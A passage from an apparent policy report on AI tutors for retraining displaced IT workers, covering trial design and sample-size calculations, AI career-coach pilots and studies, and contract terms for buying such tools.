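Employers can help set the pass marks. A trainee who does well with AI but poorly alone might suit a help desk with an experienced colleague nearby. One who misses most of the AI's errors isn't ready for help desk work, with or without that support, however many tickets they close.

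### A trial with three arms

None of the studies so far shows whether a restrained tutor gives displaced workers lasting skill. A programme could find out by randomly assigning learners to the usual course, the same course with a restrained tutor, or the same course with an open chatbot. All three groups should have the same hours, instructors and help with placement, so that any differences come from the AI.

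Comparing the first two groups would show whether the tutor is worth buying, and comparing the last two would show whether its restraints help. Many people on the usual course will use their own chatbots anyway. Researchers should record this but keep those people in the analysis, because a government would face the same situation.

Everyone would take both tests at the end of the course and again six months later, with new faults. After two years, researchers would use tax or payroll records to compare earnings, and a short survey to see who still works in IT. They should pay people to return for the six-month tests, since those who have found jobs may be too busy. In the hint-writing experiment, 97 students took the first test and only 62 took the second.

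The number of people each group needs depends on d, the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations:

People per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on a skills test, each arm needs 15.7 / 0.04, or about 390 people. Earnings vary much more. If their standard deviation is $20,000, a gain of $1,000 a year is 0.05 standard deviations, so each arm needs about 6,300 people.

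Randomising whole classes raises both numbers, because classmates tend to get similar results. Each arm needs 1.9 times as many people, using the same correction as for the Per Scholas tutoring trial (19 people per class, with 5% of the variation in results lying between classes).

| Smallest effect worth detecting | Per arm, randomising individuals | Per arm, randomising classes | All three arms, randomising classes |
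|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations on a skills test | 390 | 750 | 2,200 |
| $5,000 a year in earnings | 250 | 480 | 1,400 |
| $1,000 a year in earnings | 6,300 | 11,900 | 36,000 |

Ignoring the fact that people were assigned in groups can make weak evidence look strong. Rotter and colleagues assigned nine workshop sessions to three conditions but analysed the data as if they had assigned each student separately. If 5% of the variation in outcomes lay between sessions, their 105 students would provide about as much information as 70 independent students.

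Randomising individuals would avoid most of the extra cost, but classmates could share logins and tips, which would reduce the differences between the arms. Individual randomisation makes more sense for learners who study alone at home.

Low use of the tutor increases the required sample size just as much. If the tutor adds 0.2 standard deviations for people who use it but only 55% do, the average effect of offering it is 0.11, and each arm needs about 1,300 people even before allowing for the grouping of learners into classes. Scheduling tutor sessions in class could therefore improve the course and make the trial cheaper.

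A large provider could run the skills part of this trial, since the Per Scholas tutoring trial enrolled 2,543 people. A trial of that size, with whole classes assigned to three arms, would reliably detect an earnings gain of about $3,750 a year or more, but probably not one of $1,000. The two earnings trials in the *Per Scholas Evidence Summary* detected gains with only 1,143 people in total because the gains were so large. Several states would probably have to pool their learners to detect the effect of a tutor alone on earnings. Otherwise, a finding of "no significant effect on earnings" after two years would be very weak evidence about the tutor.

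### AI career coaches and trials under way

Several current projects use AI to help people look for work, not to teach them a trade. Per Scholas and the non-profit CareerVillage tested an AI career coach with more than 300 learners in two pilots. One version was flexible, and the other made the coach part of weekly classes from the start. Per Scholas reports that in the second version, 92% of learners used the coach and 89% of cybersecurity learners got certified.

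Far more learners used the coach than the exam tutor. But the charity's announcement gives no matching figures for the flexible version, so it's hard to tell how much the timetable helped. It also gives no results on jobs.

A larger study at Per Scholas will track who finds work and how long it takes, with final results due in summer 2028, according to AIR's *Helping People Land Better Jobs Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. AIR's *Accelerating Careers Through AI* describes the three tools being studied, which help people tailor their CVs, practise interviews and check how well their skills match a vacancy. The first phase compares five combinations of tools and staff support, and the second uses the most promising combination across sites. If every site adopts the tools at once, though, researchers will have trouble separating the effect of the tools from changes in the job market.

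A trial in Kenya has a stronger design. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* randomly assigned about 4,000 young jobseekers to guidance from an AI, a human mentor, both or neither. Some of those assigned to AI guidance got only a recommendation, while others also had a conversation about how to act on it. The main results will cover employment, earnings and how well the job suits the person, all measured six to nine months later.

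The Kenyan plan also shows how much allowing for groups affects the size of the effect a trial can detect. In an early version, which allowed for similar results among people with the same mentor, the smallest detectable effect was 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. The current version drops that allowance because the lottery assigned individuals. Its smallest detectable effect is 0.096, partly because it also uses a less demanding, one-sided test. Dropping the allowance is reasonable for people who only used the AI, but a good or bad mentor could still affect many jobseekers at once.

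Early experience suggests that advice alone won't be enough. After piloting a careers chatbot, the non-profit SkillUp concluded that AI also has to help people act. MDRC's *How Can AI Help Job Seekers?* (2026), which draws on an evaluation of an AI career coach, found AI useful for early exploration but still recommends personal support from staff. So an AI coach could help Denise rehearse an interview, but it shouldn't replace the person who calls employers.

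### What to put in the contract

A programme has most bargaining power before it signs with a supplier, so it should settle four things then.

1. Denise and the programme can both export her records at any time, in a format other software can read. The records should include her attempts, the hints she used, her test results and which AI model she worked with. Kadir's system already stores the provider and model with each coaching reply. The programme should try loading a sample export into a rival product before it signs.
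2. The supplier gives at least 60 days' notice before it changes the model or the tutor's instructions, and keeps the old version running until the current class finishes. Staff can then run the new version on a fixed set of tickets to see whether it gives away more answers. In a trial, an unannounced change could leave researchers comparing two different tutors under one name.
3. The programme can switch suppliers without a penalty and keeps the practice tickets and exams its staff wrote. It should pay monthly, not years in advance, in case the supplier closes as AllHere and IronCircle did. It could also run a tutor itself, like the campus system in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026).
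4. The programme publishes results for everyone it offered a place, and the supplier can't block them. The results should include both tests, the share of people working in IT after six months, and earnings after two years. Paying the supplier according to job placements is riskier, because it would have a reason to favour applicants who would find work anyway.

A small college may struggle to get these terms from a large AI company, but a government can set minimum standards for every supplier. In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets safety standards for AI products in schools and colleges, and officials added standards on cognitive development in January 2026. In the *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, the minister said AI must "encourage, not spoon feed". A labour ministry could write similar standards for adult retraining and require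 suppliers to show how learners perform without the product.
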